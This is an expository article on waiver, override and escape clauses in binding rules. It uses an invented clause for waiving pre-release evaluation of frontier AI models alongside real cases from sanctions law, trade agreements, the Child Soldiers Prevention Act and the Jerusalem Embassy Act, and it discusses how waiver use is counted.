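# Waiver and override clauses in binding AI safety rules

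## What a waiver clause is and how its use is counted

A waiver clause lets a named official or a company's leadership set aside a binding rule in a particular case. Sanctions laws, trade agreements and environmental statutes have contained such clauses for decades, and rules on artificial intelligence have begun to include them. Suppose a statute forbids developers to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, until an independent evaluator has tested it for dangerous abilities. Without a waiver clause, a developer whose evaluator was behind schedule would have to wait, and so would a government that wanted the model that week to help trace an attack on the power grid.

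A waiver clause added to this rule might let the director of the national AI agency waive the evaluation for a named model, for up to 90 days, after certifying in writing that its release is vital to national security. The prohibition would still cover every model, but the director could lift it temporarily for any one of them by signing a certification. Developers would then have a reason to lobby the director as well as to pass the evaluation.

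A developer that releases an untested model under a waiver has broken no law. A waiver therefore differs from the more common case of nonenforcement, in which an agency notices a violation and takes no action. Barron and Rakoff (2013) write in *In Defense of Big Waiver* that "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." If an agency decides not to sue, the developer remains liable until the time limit for suing runs out, and the agency may still change its decision.

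### Neighbouring terms

An *override* comes from a higher authority. If the agency has refused to allow a model's release and the President orders it anyway, the President has overridden the agency. A chief executive who releases a model over the objection of the company's own safety team is also using an override. An *exemption* needs no decision each time it is used, because the drafters wrote it in advance for a whole class, such as models that never leave a university laboratory. There may therefore be no record to count. *Derogation* is the European Union's term for a permitted departure from a legal requirement. Some derogations need a decision each time and others are standing exemptions, so anyone comparing figures has to check which kind they cover.

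An *extension* gives a developer more time to comply while it continues to offer the model. Ten extensions in a row can have the same effect as a waiver without anyone finding that a waiver was justified.

The term *licence* causes the most trouble in counting. Where a rule forbids an activity unless an authority permits it, getting permission is the ordinary way to comply. An agency that licensed 95 out of 100 releases might be running its system exactly as the drafters intended, but if it waived the evaluation for 95 out of 100 models, the evaluation rule would hardly apply.

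Waivers also differ in size. Barron and Rakoff call a power to handle occasional exceptions "little waiver". For example, Congress forbids the export of uninspected grain, but the Secretary of Agriculture may waive the inspection in an emergency. "Big waiver" lets an agency set aside the core of a statute. The REAL ID Act of 2005 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to waive all legal requirements that obstruct the building of a border fence, and successive waivers have set aside more than thirty federal statutes. The invented AI clause is a little waiver as long as the director uses it for stalled evaluations, but it would be a big one if the director could suspend evaluation for the whole industry and substitute other conditions.

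### The parts of a clause

For example, section 9411 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 2017, lets the President exempt a particular person from certain Iran-related sanctions. The table compares it with a fuller version of the invented clause.

| Part | Invented AI clause | Section 9411 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard: what the decision-maker must find | Release is vital to national security | Waiver is vital to US national security interests |
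| Decision-maker | Director of the AI agency | The President, who has delegated the function to the Secretary of State, in consultation with the Treasury |
| Certification: a signed statement that the conditions hold, with reasons | Signed by the director personally | A presidential determination, with a "specific and detailed rationale" |
| Fallback obligation: a substitute duty during the waiver | Limited access and daily misuse monitoring | None |
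| Duration | Up to 90 days | Up to 180 days |
| Renewal | On a fresh certification | Any number of times, on a new determination and report at least 15 days before expiry |
| Reporting | To the legislature within a week | To congressional committees at least 30 days before the waiver starts |
| Outside check | An independent panel can end the waiver | None in the text |

If the President lets a waiver under section 9411 expire, the duty to impose sanctions returns. This is called *reversion*, and it makes a time limit effective because doing nothing restores the rule. The 30-day notice gives members of Congress time to read the report and object, but it is weaker than it looks because, under a later subsection, the President need not impose or maintain the sanctions during those 30 days once the report has gone to Congress.

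Section 9411 has no fallback obligation, but the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law of 2010, does. A state may obtain a waiver from large parts of that law only if its own plan offers coverage at least as comprehensive and as affordable, to a comparable number of residents, without adding to the federal deficit. The state can then use different methods but must still meet the law's goals. Barron and Rakoff, who favour broad waiver power, hold this clause up as serious drafting but regard the border-fence clause as badly designed. Under the border-fence clause, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides alone, must publish the decision but need not explain it, and can be challenged in court only for an alleged breach of the Constitution.

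### Why lawmakers write a way out

The simplest reason for a waiver clause is that drafters cannot list every emergency in advance. They could exempt the emergencies they foresee, but for the rest they let someone in office at the time decide.

Waivers also give the executive bargaining power, both abroad and at home. Tama (2025) points out in *How Congress Can Shape America's Use of Economic Sanctions* that a president under an inflexible mandate cannot offer a foreign government relief in return for concessions. In 2011 the US Secretary of Education used waivers to set new policy, offering to waive violations of the No Child Left Behind Act, a school-accountability law, only for states that adopted policies Congress had declined to pass. Black recounts in *Federalizing Education by Waiver?* that eighty per cent of the states' schools faced serious sanctions under the Act, and that the states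 had little choice but to accept.

Economists have studied a third reason under the name of commitment and flexibility. A government's promise of low inflation works only if people believe the government will keep it even when doing so hurts. A promise that is more damaging to break is easier to believe, but also more dangerous to make. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the damage from going back on a promise as a key reason policymakers hold back from strong exchange-rate commitments.

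Susanne Lohmann proposed a middle course in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to overrule the banker, though using it does the government some harm. That harm outweighs the benefit of an override when a shock is small, so the banker carries on. When a shock is very large, the government would override, so the banker gives way in advance. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* summarises the outcome as a central bank that responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones. An override power can therefore shape behaviour without anyone using it. An AI evaluator who expects the director to waive an unwelcome delay may shorten the tests beforehand, in which case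 no waiver is recorded.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies related reasoning to trade agreements, most of which contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a concession without breaching the agreement. In the paper's model, two governments have promised each other low trade barriers. In every period, chance determines how hard each government's firms press it for protection. Neither government can foresee this pressure or observe the pressure on the other. A government can keep its promise, or it can invoke the escape clause, pay a penalty and return next period in good standing. If it cheats instead, the other government stops cooperating for good.

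The effect of an escape clause depends on its penalty. A government keeps its promise while the gain from trade protection is smaller than the penalty, and accepts the penalty and uses the clause once the gain is larger. This holds only up to a ceiling, the point at which accepting the penalty and returning to the agreement is worth no more than leaving it. If the penalty is above the ceiling, no government uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. With no penalty, Rosendorff and Milner argue, governments would invoke the clause constantly and the agreement would mean little. They conclude that governments facing uncertain pressure at home do best with a moderate penalty, and that such a clause makes agreements easier to sign and helps them last longer.

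Making a clause burdensome to invoke is also useful because the person invoking it usually knows more than anyone checking. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) analyzes governments with private information about the political pressure on them. Every government can claim exceptional pressure if invoking the clause carries no burden, but a heavy burden leaves those under mild pressure with no reason to pretend.

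Rosendorff and Milner's trade model assumes that the next period starts afresh, since a government can remove a tariff. This assumption fits AI poorly. A developer that has published an AI model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, cannot get them back when a 90-day waiver ends. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms-control treaties have seldom allowed temporary escape, and they suggest this is because leaders face fewer domestic surprises in that field. Irreversibility seems at least as good an explanation, because missiles built during six months without limits would still exist when the limits returned.

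Barron and Rakoff defend big waiver by arguing that Congress will write a detailed scheme if it knows that an agency can correct it later. The agency can then compare its changes with that scheme, and "at least as good as this" guides it better than "something good". Without waivers, Congress would either leave outdated statutes in force or delegate to agencies without guidance.

They concede that legislators can abuse waivers by taking credit for a rule they know to be unworkable and then attacking the president who waives it. Estreicher and Menashi (2017), in *Taking Steel Seizure Seriously*, object instead to how waivers were used for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Congress had allowed waivers for individual cases, and President Obama combined them to lift nuclear-related sanctions across the board, although majorities in both houses opposed the agreement. Estreicher and Menashi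 argue that he replaced Congress's policy with his own. The dispute is partly about how to read particular statutes, but it also exposes a gap in drafting, because limits on each waiver do not limit their combined effect.

### The cost of invoking

The common core of these models fits in a few lines. Let *b* be the benefit an official sees in setting the rule aside in a given case, and *c* the cost to the official of invoking the clause: the work of writing the reasons, the criticism afterwards, any compensation owed. The official invokes the clause when *b* is greater than *c*. If benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the share of cases with a waiver is

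(100 − *c*) / 100.

If the burden of signing a waiver falls from 90 to 10, use of the waiver rises from 10% to 90%, even though the rule and the cases stay the same.

The cost to the official of granting a waiver should equal the harm the waiver does, even if a higher cost would reduce use further. Suppose that each waiver does harm worth 70 to the public, on the same scale. A waiver is then justified only when its benefit exceeds 70, as it does in 30 cases out of 100. At a cost of 10, the official grants 90 waivers, 60 of which do more harm than good. At a cost of 90, the official grants 10 justified waivers but refuses 20 others that are also justified. At a cost of 70, the official grants only the 30 that are justified. Rosendorff and Milner point to the same logic in contract law, where the theory of efficient breach holds that a party should be free to break a contract if it pays the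 appropriate damages. If a waiver could do harm worth more than 100, no benefit on this scale would justify it, and the drafters should leave the clause out.

The official may also be able to evade the rule without a waiver, by quietly ignoring it or by redefining the case so that the rule no longer covers it. Suppose the official loses 80 by evading the rule and 90 by using a waiver. The official will then never ask for a waiver and will evade the rule in the 20% of cases where the benefit exceeds 80. Recorded use of the waiver will be zero, even though the rule has failed in those cases.

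Trade law offers a rough test of whether governments use an escape clause less when using it carries a penalty. A government that invoked Article XIX, the escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Antidumping duties, which a government may place on imports sold below fair value, offered similar protection without requiring compensation or allowing retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, and more than 2,000 uses of the antidumping clause since 1970.

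The gap runs in the direction the model predicts, but Article XIX also required stricter proof of injury, in addition to placing a greater burden on governments. The economists Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa think American firms preferred antidumping complaints because they were more likely to win them. Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape-clause petitions failed so often because granting one was burdensome for the government. The negotiators of the Uruguay Round, which produced the World Trade Organization, evidently believed that this burden mattered. To draw governments back to the escape clause, they removed the right to retaliate during its first three years of use and banned one of the less burdensome substitutes, the "voluntary" export limits that importing countries had been extracting from their partners.

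### Three ways to count use

Those GATT totals are counts of uses without a denominator, and many published figures on waivers have the same defect. An invented example makes it easier to see how much the choice of measure matters. In it, two agencies, A and B, each administer the evaluation rule for 20 frontier models that together have a billion users.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Models given a waiver | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
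| Share of cases | 10% | 60% |
| Users of those models | 700 million | 30 million |
| Share of value | 70% | 3% |
| Most consecutive renewals | 6 | 0 |

B looks six times as lax as A by *invocation rate*, the share of covered cases in which an official used the waiver, but A is more than twenty times as lax as B by share of value, measured here in users. Measuring value by computing power or revenue instead might give yet another ranking. A safety regulator would most like to weight cases by expected harm, which nobody can measure well.

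The number of consecutive renewals shows how long a model has been under a waiver, which neither percentage does. One of A's two models has had a 90-day waiver renewed six times in a row, so it has gone about 21 months without the evaluation the statute requires.

The waiver rate also depends on the denominator. If 16 of A's 20 models passed their evaluations on time, and A granted waivers to two of the other four, it waived the requirement for 10% of all its models but 50% of those that needed a waiver. The numerator depends on what counts as a use. For the Iran agreement, by Estreicher and Menashi's account, the Secretary of State sent Congress a single letter that invoked eight waiver provisions to lift seventeen sanctions provisions. This can be counted as one, eight or seventeen uses, depending on whether the count is of letters, waiver provisions invoked or sanctions provisions lifted.

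### The selection problem

If a careful count shows that a waiver clause is used heavily, the reason may be that the executive dislikes the rule, not that the drafters made the clause too loose. Legislatures have the most reason to add a waiver clause when they expect the executive to dislike the rule.

Barron and Rakoff describe how this happens when different parties control Congress and the presidency. The president's opponents get to write their preferred policy into law. His allies can vote for it, and he can sign it, because the waiver protects him. The defence authorisation act for 2012, for example, required military custody for certain terrorism suspects, and the administration fought hard over the wording of the waiver. President Obama called the custody section unnecessary and signed on the understanding that he had the "full and unencumbered ability to waive any military custody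 requirement". Two months later he issued a directive waiving some of the act's restrictions. The section might not have become law without the waiver, so it would be odd to treat the waiver's use as a failure of drafting.

In a small model, an official waives a rule whenever the benefit of doing so exceeds the burden of invoking the clause, which is fixed at 60. For an official who is neutral about the rule, the benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the official waives it in 40% of cases. An official who opposed the rule from the start sees some benefit in setting it aside every time, so the benefits are spread evenly from 50 to 100. That official waives the rule in 80% of cases, although the clause and the burden of invoking it are the same.

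It is less clear how strong the selection effect is in practice. Tama's earlier article, *Forcing the President's Hand* (2020), found that American legislators overcome presidential opposition to their sanctions proposals surprisingly often, and selection should be strong in that setting. But it also found that presidents often carry out such laws despite thinking them unwise, and in 2025 Tama reported that most sanctions laws with a waiver still lead to sanctions. He suggests that having to issue a waiver forces officials to decide and gives supporters of the sanctions a chance to argue for them. However, he counts by law, so a law under which a president sanctioned three firms and spared thirty would still count as one that led to sanctions.

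Some comparisons avoid part of the difficulty. One can track how often a single clause is used under successive administrations with different views of the rule, or how its use changes when a legislature rewrites the clause but not the underlying duty. When one official holds two waiver powers over similar cases and one is harder to invoke, the difference in how often the official uses them is better evidence about drafting than either rate alone.

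## The legal standard and the certification

A January 2019 law changed the waiver clause in the Child Soldiers Prevention Act, which bans certain American arms sales and military aid to governments that use child soldiers. Before the change, a president could waive the ban for a country by finding that doing so was in the national interest. Now the president must also certify that the country's government is taking "effective and continuing steps" to address the problem. There are figures on the clause's use before and after the change, so it is one of the few cases in which to look for evidence that a certification restrains the official who signs it.

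### The range of standards

American sanctions laws use a few phrases for the legal standard. Rennack (2005), in *China*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (the research staff of Congress), identified "national interest" as the easiest standard to meet and "essential to national security interests" as the one many consider the most rigorous. The phrases differ in subject and in degree. National security is narrower than the national interest, which a large export order can serve, and a waiver can serve an interest without being essential to it. Section 9411, the Iran clause, requires a waiver to be "vital" to national security interests, which is near the strict end in both subject and degree.

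All of these phrases require a judgement, usually made by the official who wants the waiver. Drafters who want something outsiders can check have to add a factual condition, and it matters a lot whether they join it with "or" or "and". After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress let the President end sanctions on China if China had made enough progress on certain human rights standards or if ending them was in the national interest. A president could therefore rely on the national interest alone, without showing any progress. President Clinton did so in January 2001, in the last days of his term, to resume American funding for feasibility studies in China. A separate ban on indirect aid to China, in force from fiscal year 1993 until Congress dropped it for 2002, had little effect because, as Rennack notes, the President waived it each year.

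The 2019 change to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act joined two waiver requirements with "and", so the President must now find that the waiver is in the national interest and certify a fact about the other government.

### How the Child Soldiers Prevention Act works

Congress passed the Child Soldiers Prevention Act in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023) describes the yearly cycle. The Secretary of State must first list every country whose armed forces, police, other security forces or government-supported militias recruited or used child soldiers in the previous year. The State Department publishes the list in its annual report on human trafficking, which is due by 30 June.

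The ban then applies without any further decision. In the fiscal year that begins on 1 October, a listed government may not receive peacekeeping funds, military training, surplus equipment, grants to pay for American weapons, or licences to buy military equipment commercially. The Act exempts some of this aid in advance, such as peacekeeping money for programmes that support respect for human rights.

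The President has until the end of September to decide on waivers. Ryan Fletcher, a researcher at the Stimson Center, wrote in *The US cannot be complicit in allowing child soldiers*, published in The Hill, that these decisions often involve several agencies and outside experts, who weigh the US interest in giving the aid against the chance to press for reform. A full waiver lifts the whole ban for a country, and a partial waiver lifts it for some kinds of aid.

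The President sends the certification to the relevant committees of Congress, with a justification, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. According to the Stimson Center's *About CSPA*, the 2019 law also requires the State Department to report publicly each year on how much aid it withheld, how much it provided under waivers, and why.

The waiver provision does not define "effective" or require anyone outside the executive branch to check whether the certification is true. Committee members and campaigners can ask questions. Human Rights Watch told a United Nations committee in 2017 that it and other groups met the State Department three times a year to discuss the Act, and that officials had never shared any benchmarks they had set for governments receiving waivers.

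The Act also lets the President reinstate banned aid by certifying that a government has carried out measures including an action plan, and has set up mechanisms to keep children out of its forces in future. A president who can get the same result by signing the easier statement has little reason to attempt this.

President Trump's memorandum in the Federal Register (2025) delegated the waiver, the certification and the notice to Congress to the Secretary of State, who already draws up the list. Since August 2025, the Secretary has therefore been able to decide both whether a government has used child soldiers and whether it will lose aid as a result. Delegation probably also makes the clause easier to invoke, since a waiver no longer needs the President's own signature.

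### Share of cases and share of value

The Stimson Center keeps the only consolidated record of the Act's use. Its *Data and Trends* estimates that presidents have waived the ban for more than $7 billion in arms sales and military aid over 14 years, about 97% of the total covered by the law.

To get this figure, researchers take the listed countries from the trafficking reports and the waivers from the Federal Register. They add up the relevant aid and arms sales from budget documents and other government reports, and classify each amount as waived or prohibited. The Stimson Center (2026) calls the result an approximation. Some recent amounts are estimates or budget requests, and the figures for fiscal year 2024 repeat the estimate for 2023. Arms sales are counted at the value the government authorised, which may be more than the buyer receives.

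An earlier Stimson count, which Human Rights Watch cited in 2017, shows that how often waivers are used can differ widely from how much aid they cover. Between 2010 and 2016 the US had 56 opportunities to block aid, one for each country on each year's list. Presidents granted a full or partial waiver in nearly 60% of these cases, but the waivers covered 95% of the aid. They allowed more than $1.2 billion and blocked about $61 million.

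The difference arises because many of the countries without a waiver had little or no American aid to lose. The Stimson Center's *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, which covers the first five years, lists nearly $314 million authorised for Yemen and nothing withheld. Syria received no waiver, but it was getting none of the kinds of aid covered. A count of cases gives the two countries equal weight, so they offset each other. Of the roughly $35 million withheld in those years, about $33 million was withheld from the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

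The dollar totals are less reliable than the percentages. In *Waiving Away the Problem*, Fletcher and Stohl put the sum waived under President Obama alone at over $2 billion, far above the earlier total, but the share of value he waived at 94%, almost the same as before. They also count 160 waivers since 2010, far more than the number of countries that received one, presumably because they count each type of aid separately.

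### Before and after the certification requirement

If the new certification made waivers harder to grant, the waiver rate should have dropped from 2019 onward. The table gives the rate for each list. The 2019 figures come from Common Dreams' *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers to Countries Violating Anti-Child Soldier* (2019), and those for 2020 to 2023 come from successive editions of the Congressional Research Service's briefing. For 2024, the list's length comes from the 315th Airlift Wing, an American reserve unit that reprinted part of the trafficking report, and the waivers come from the published determinations.

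| List | President granting waivers | Countries listed | Waived in full or in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | Obama | 56 in total | | Nearly 60% |
| 2019 | Trump | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2020 | Trump | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 2021 | Biden | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2022 | Biden | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| 2023 | Biden | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2024 | Biden, then Trump | 17 | 8 | 47% |

The six later lists produced waivers in 47 of 86 cases, or 55%, slightly below the earlier rate. Use of the clause rose, however, when measured by value. Fletcher and Stohl estimate that President Trump, whose first term straddled the change, waived the ban for about 97% of the covered arms sales and aid. They estimate roughly 99% for President Biden, who took office after the change, based on the data then available.

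The certification also doesn't explain when the rate fell. In the first three years under the new rule, the rate was slightly higher than in the Obama years, and it fell only in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *US Stops Funding Some Militaries Using Child Soldiers* (2022) welcomed that year's decision as firmer pressure. A record seven of the 12 listed countries received no waiver, and for the first time no country received a full one.

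A change of president does not explain the fall either, since President Biden had granted waivers to ten of 15 countries the year before. The fall was mostly due to changes in which countries were on the list. The Congressional Research Service's October 2022 edition shows that Iraq, Libya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey left the list that year, and its May 2022 edition shows that all five had received waivers in 2021. Of the ten countries on the list in both years, five had waivers in 2021 and three had them in 2022, after Mali and South Sudan lost theirs.

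Even that loss had little practical effect. The State Department had planned no covered aid in the following fiscal year for any of the seven countries without a waiver. Of the countries for which it had planned aid, President Biden granted waivers to all eight in 2021 and all four in 2022. Partial waivers left some kinds of aid banned, but Human Rights Watch estimated that four of the countries would still receive at least $234 million.

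For the first four lists under the new rule, the Congressional Research Service's briefings mention one country, Mali, that lost planned aid because it had no waiver. President Trump did not grant it one in 2020, and it lost $850,000 in military training. These figures could understate the law's effect, because officials may not plan aid that they expect the ban to block. But nothing in them suggests that a president wanted to grant a waiver and held back because he could not sign the certification.

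The share of listed countries with a waiver also fell because the list grew. The list averaged eight countries a year up to 2016 and 14 in the six later years shown. Several of the additions, such as Iran and Venezuela, were countries that the US had no plans to arm, so adding them lowered the share even though no one had refused them a waiver.

The 2019 law did visibly broaden the criteria for the list. Afghanistan had stayed off it for years despite well-documented recruitment of children, because the State Department argued that the forces responsible fell outside the Act. Congress extended the Act to police and other security forces, and Afghanistan appeared on the next list. It received waivers in 2019 and 2020.

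A country left off the list needs no waiver, so the waiver count misses some of the Act's failures. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Secretary of State Tillerson had overruled his staff to remove Burma and Iraq from the list. In an article on the State Department's human rights reports, the Stimson Center says Saudi Arabia stayed off the 2019 list over the objections of department experts. It also says Turkey was taken off in 2022 after protesting against its listing the year before, although the department acknowledged reports that Turkey was still supporting groups that recruited children. Turkey had a full waiver in 2021, so its removal lowered the 2022 waiver rate without subjecting it to the ban.

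### The certification as signed

The certifications help explain why the new requirement had so little effect. Biden's *Presidential Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2024) specifies in a long paragraph which kinds of aid each of seven countries may receive, then certifies in one sentence that "the governments of the above countries" are taking effective and continuing steps. The reasons are in a separate memorandum to Congress.

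One of the seven governments is Russia's. Its waiver covers only export licences connected with the International Space Station, which astronauts from both countries use. The reason for granting it was obvious and unrelated to child soldiers. But the Act allows no waiver without the certification, so the President had to vouch for Russia's conduct on child soldiers to keep the space station supplied. When a factual condition applies to every waiver, whatever its purpose, officials will sometimes have to choose between refusing a sensible waiver and signing a doubtful statement. The Russian case suggests that they prefer to sign the doubtful statement.

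By 2022, Somalia had received waivers for ten years in a row. The United Nations documented 135 cases of child recruitment by its army and police in 2021, and President Biden certified its efforts again in October 2022. The certification concerns steps rather than results, so it could be accurate even while recruitment continued. The word "effective" seems to require some results, but the provision sets no number or trend to measure them against.

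The public reports have been of limited use as a check. The first, which the State Department issued in 2020, covered $17 million in waived aid, and Inkstick's *A Record Number of Countries Are Using Child Soldiers* noted that some of the justification seemed to be missing. The reports are also due too early, in mid-June, and have covered spending only up to April. The Congressional Research Service points out that much security aid may go out near the end of the fiscal year, in September. No later report is required to add the missing spending. The waivers themselves can also be published late. The Secretary of State issued Mali's waiver for the 2021 list under delegated authority, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register only in January 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*.

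The executive has also begun to miss the deadline for the list, first in 2023, when the list came out in September instead of June. The Stimson Center records the release of the 2025 list on 19 February 2026, nearly eight months late and more than four months into the fiscal year it was supposed to govern. The Act sets no penalty for lateness, and until the list is published, nobody outside the government can tell which countries should need a waiver.

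The most recent waivers are broader than those of 2022. President Biden gave Turkey a partial waiver in September 2023 and widened it to a full one in June 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump granted Turkey another full waiver in August 2025, eight weeks before the fiscal year ended (Federal Register, 2025). The State Department's determination of March 2026, the first under the new delegation, grants full waivers to Ethiopia and Libya and partial ones to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Russia (Federal Register, 2026). Libya's previous waiver had been partial. Russia's is again limited to the space station.

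### The case for the waivers

Successive administrations have defended the waivers by arguing that the aid gives the US influence over how foreign armies behave, and that some of these armies are fighting enemies the US also wants to defeat. According to the justification for Somalia, training and peacekeeping funds help build "effective and rights-respecting security forces", and equipment helps the country fight al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that the State Department holds responsible for the vast majority of child recruitment there. If that is right, cutting off aid to the Somali army could allow al-Shabaab to recruit more children.

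The US government has gone further and described the waiver as part of the pressure on governments. In a 2016 report to the United Nations, quoted by Human Rights Watch, it argued that waivers can "act as a tool in stopping recruitment of children into armed conflict" because officials link them to specific actions by each government.

Human Rights Watch replied that it did not find this credible. Only one of the seven kinds of aid it examined, military education and training, might include instruction in human rights. The other six were almost entirely weapons, equipment and the money to buy them. When Iraq first appeared on the list in 2016, it immediately received a full waiver that allowed an estimated $150 million in military financing.

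This objection is stronger against the full waivers than against many of the partial ones. In 2024 the Central African Republic's waiver covered military education and training, plus commercial licences related to other American aid. The waivers for Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo covered the same things and peacekeeping funds. These partial waivers fit the argument about influence reasonably well. The counter-terrorism argument is harder to judge from outside, but it does not depend on the aid improving anyone's conduct. It would justify a waiver for Somalia even if the Somali government did nothing about child soldiers, which the certification was supposed to rule out.

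Fletcher and Stohl make a different complaint about partial waivers, that a government may accept losing some aid so it can keep using children. They concede that withholding even part of the aid has changed a government's behaviour in other cases.

The best example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2012 President Obama granted it only a partial waiver, and the State Department announced that it would withhold military financing and the training of a battalion until the Congolese government signed a United Nations action plan on child soldiers. The government signed within five days. The plan must have been nearly ready, so the announcement probably sped up the signing rather than causing the whole change of policy. Still, Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that recruitment by government forces had since fallen to nearly zero.

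Rwanda is weaker evidence. The US withheld all covered aid in 2013 because Rwanda supported M23, a Congolese rebel group that recruited children by force. M23 surrendered within weeks, but it had just lost to a Congolese offensive backed by the United Nations, and other governments were also putting pressure on Rwanda.

In the Congolese case, the US stated publicly what the Congolese government had to do and which aid depended on it. Anyone could see whether the government had signed. The certification that Congress added seven years later does not require a named action or a deadline. When Human Rights Watch wrote to the United Nations committee in 2017, it knew of no other country for which the US had publicly tied a waiver to a specific step.

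## Time limits and repeated renewal

When any waiver with a time limit expires, the original rule applies again unless someone renews the waiver. To renew it under the invented AI clause, the director must review the case afresh every 90 days and certify that the release is still vital to national security.

An open-ended waiver stays in force until somebody acts to end it, which may be long after the emergency has passed. With a time limit, the official who wants the waiver to continue has to act. Drafters can also put an end date on the rule itself, so that the rule lapses unless it is renewed. The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, for example, expires on 31 December 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran*, 2026), so its sanctions end if Congress does nothing.

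A time limit on a waiver restrains an official only if the waiver might not be renewed. Letting the rule take effect again must also have consequences, either because the rule hurts the official or because someone else can then enforce it. American foreign-policy laws have used six-month waivers since the 1990s, and their record suggests that these conditions are hard to meet.

### The Jerusalem Embassy Act

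In 1995 the American embassy to Israel was in Tel Aviv. Presidents of both parties had kept it there because moving it to Jerusalem would have implied that the city belonged to Israel, and they wanted to leave that question to negotiation. Congress passed the *Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995* by 93 votes to 5 in the Senate and 374 to 37 in the House. The act set a deadline of 31 May 1999 for opening the embassy in Jerusalem. Until the Secretary of State reported that it had officially opened there, the State Department could commit only half of its 1999 budget for acquiring and maintaining buildings abroad.

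The Clinton administration threatened to veto the Jerusalem Embassy Act, arguing that pressing the Jerusalem question too early could damage the peace talks. Congress added a waiver clause to avoid the veto, as Anderson and Schwartz (2017) recount in *On Waiving the Jerusalem Embassy Act (or Not)*. The clause lets the President suspend the Act's funding limit for six months after reporting to Congress that this is "necessary to protect the national security interests of the United States". The report must explain which interests the limit affects and how.

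At first it was unclear how many times a president could use the waiver. Mark (1999), in *Jerusalem*, a briefing for Congress, read the clause as allowing two six-month waivers, which would have ended the power by mid-2000. But the Act allows another six months "at the end of any period during which the suspension is in effect", and presidents relied on the word "any" to keep renewing the waiver. Some of the Act's sponsors had told Congress that the waiver was only for emergencies and unforeseen changes, while others accepted that a president could use it to protect the peace process.

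The legal standard was also less demanding than it seemed. The President had to find only that halving the buildings budget would harm national security, not that moving the embassy would. That budget helps pay for security at embassies around the world, so Anderson and Schwartz call the requirement relatively easy to satisfy. A harsher penalty would have made the waiver even easier to justify.

In June 1999 the White House explained that Israelis and Palestinians were about to negotiate over Jerusalem and that the US should not prejudge the result (*Clinton Memorandum Against Move of U.S. Embassy in Israel to Jerusalem*, 1999). This was a serious argument for leaving the embassy in Tel Aviv, but it was not what the Act required.

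The funding limit originally covered only the 1999 budget, but the Act extends it to the following year's budget whenever a president waives it, so the waivers also kept the threat in place. President Clinton's first memorandum therefore suspended one section of the Act, and his second, signed in the next fiscal year, had to suspend two.

### Forty waivers

Published counts of these waivers conflict. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Obama Postpones Moving U.S. Embassy to Jerusalem* (2012) called the waiver of June 2012 President Obama's fifth, but it was his seventh. After the embassy moved in 2018, the White House wrote of "more than two decades of waivers", although the first waiver was less than 19 years old. Counting the official notices can also give the wrong total, because the Federal Register printed the waiver of 15 June 2006 twice, on successive days.

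Counting each signed determination once gives a total of 40.

| President | Waivers | First signed | Last signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 4 | 17 June 1999 | 15 December 2000 |
| George W. Bush | 16 | 11 June 2001 | 4 December 2008 |
| Obama | 16 | 5 June 2009 | 1 December 2016 |
| Trump | 4 | 31 May 2017 | 7 December 2018 |

The total rests on the texts of 37 determinations, running from Clinton's *Memorandum on Suspension of Limitation Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act* (1999) to the last one in the Federal Register's *Suspension of Limitations Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act* (2018). The Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy on Jerusalem* dates another to 1 June 2016. The remaining two, from mid-2010 and mid-2014, are inferences from the six-month cycle.

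After the first waiver, presidents renewed it 39 times in a row. If each renewal had been an open question, with a one-in-ten chance that the President would refuse, the chance of 39 in a row would have been 0.9 to the power of 39, or less than 2%. The record looks more like a few decisions that officials copied out every six months. Those decisions may still have been right, because the conflict over Jerusalem remained unsettled and a president's reasons for waiting in June usually still held in December.

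The wording of the memoranda hardly changed either. President Bush's memoranda added that his administration "remains committed to beginning the process of moving our embassy to Jerusalem". President Obama's first waiver left this sentence out. Robbins (2009) noted the omission in The Washington Times and described the memoranda as pro forma.

Missing the deadline by a few days probably had no effect. According to the Federal Register, President Bush signed one waiver on 1 June 2007 and the next on 12 December, more than six months later. The waiver did not necessarily lapse, because each suspension took effect only after the determination and report had gone to Congress. Even if it did, the American fiscal year begins in October, and the State Department is unlikely to have committed half of its annual buildings budget by mid-December. The funding limit would have restricted its spending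 only months later.

### How the embassy waivers ended

President Trump had promised during his campaign to move the embassy, but on 31 May 2017 he signed a waiver to give peace negotiations a chance. The next deadline, in December, did seem to affect policy. The Congressional Research Service (2017) wrote that the deadline and the Vice President's planned trip to the region apparently explained the timing of Trump's decision to recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital and move the embassy there.

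Trump signed another waiver the same day (*Memorandum on Suspension of Limitations under the Jerusalem Embassy Act*, 2017). The embassy had not yet opened in Jerusalem, so without a waiver the funding limit would have returned while the State Department was preparing the move.

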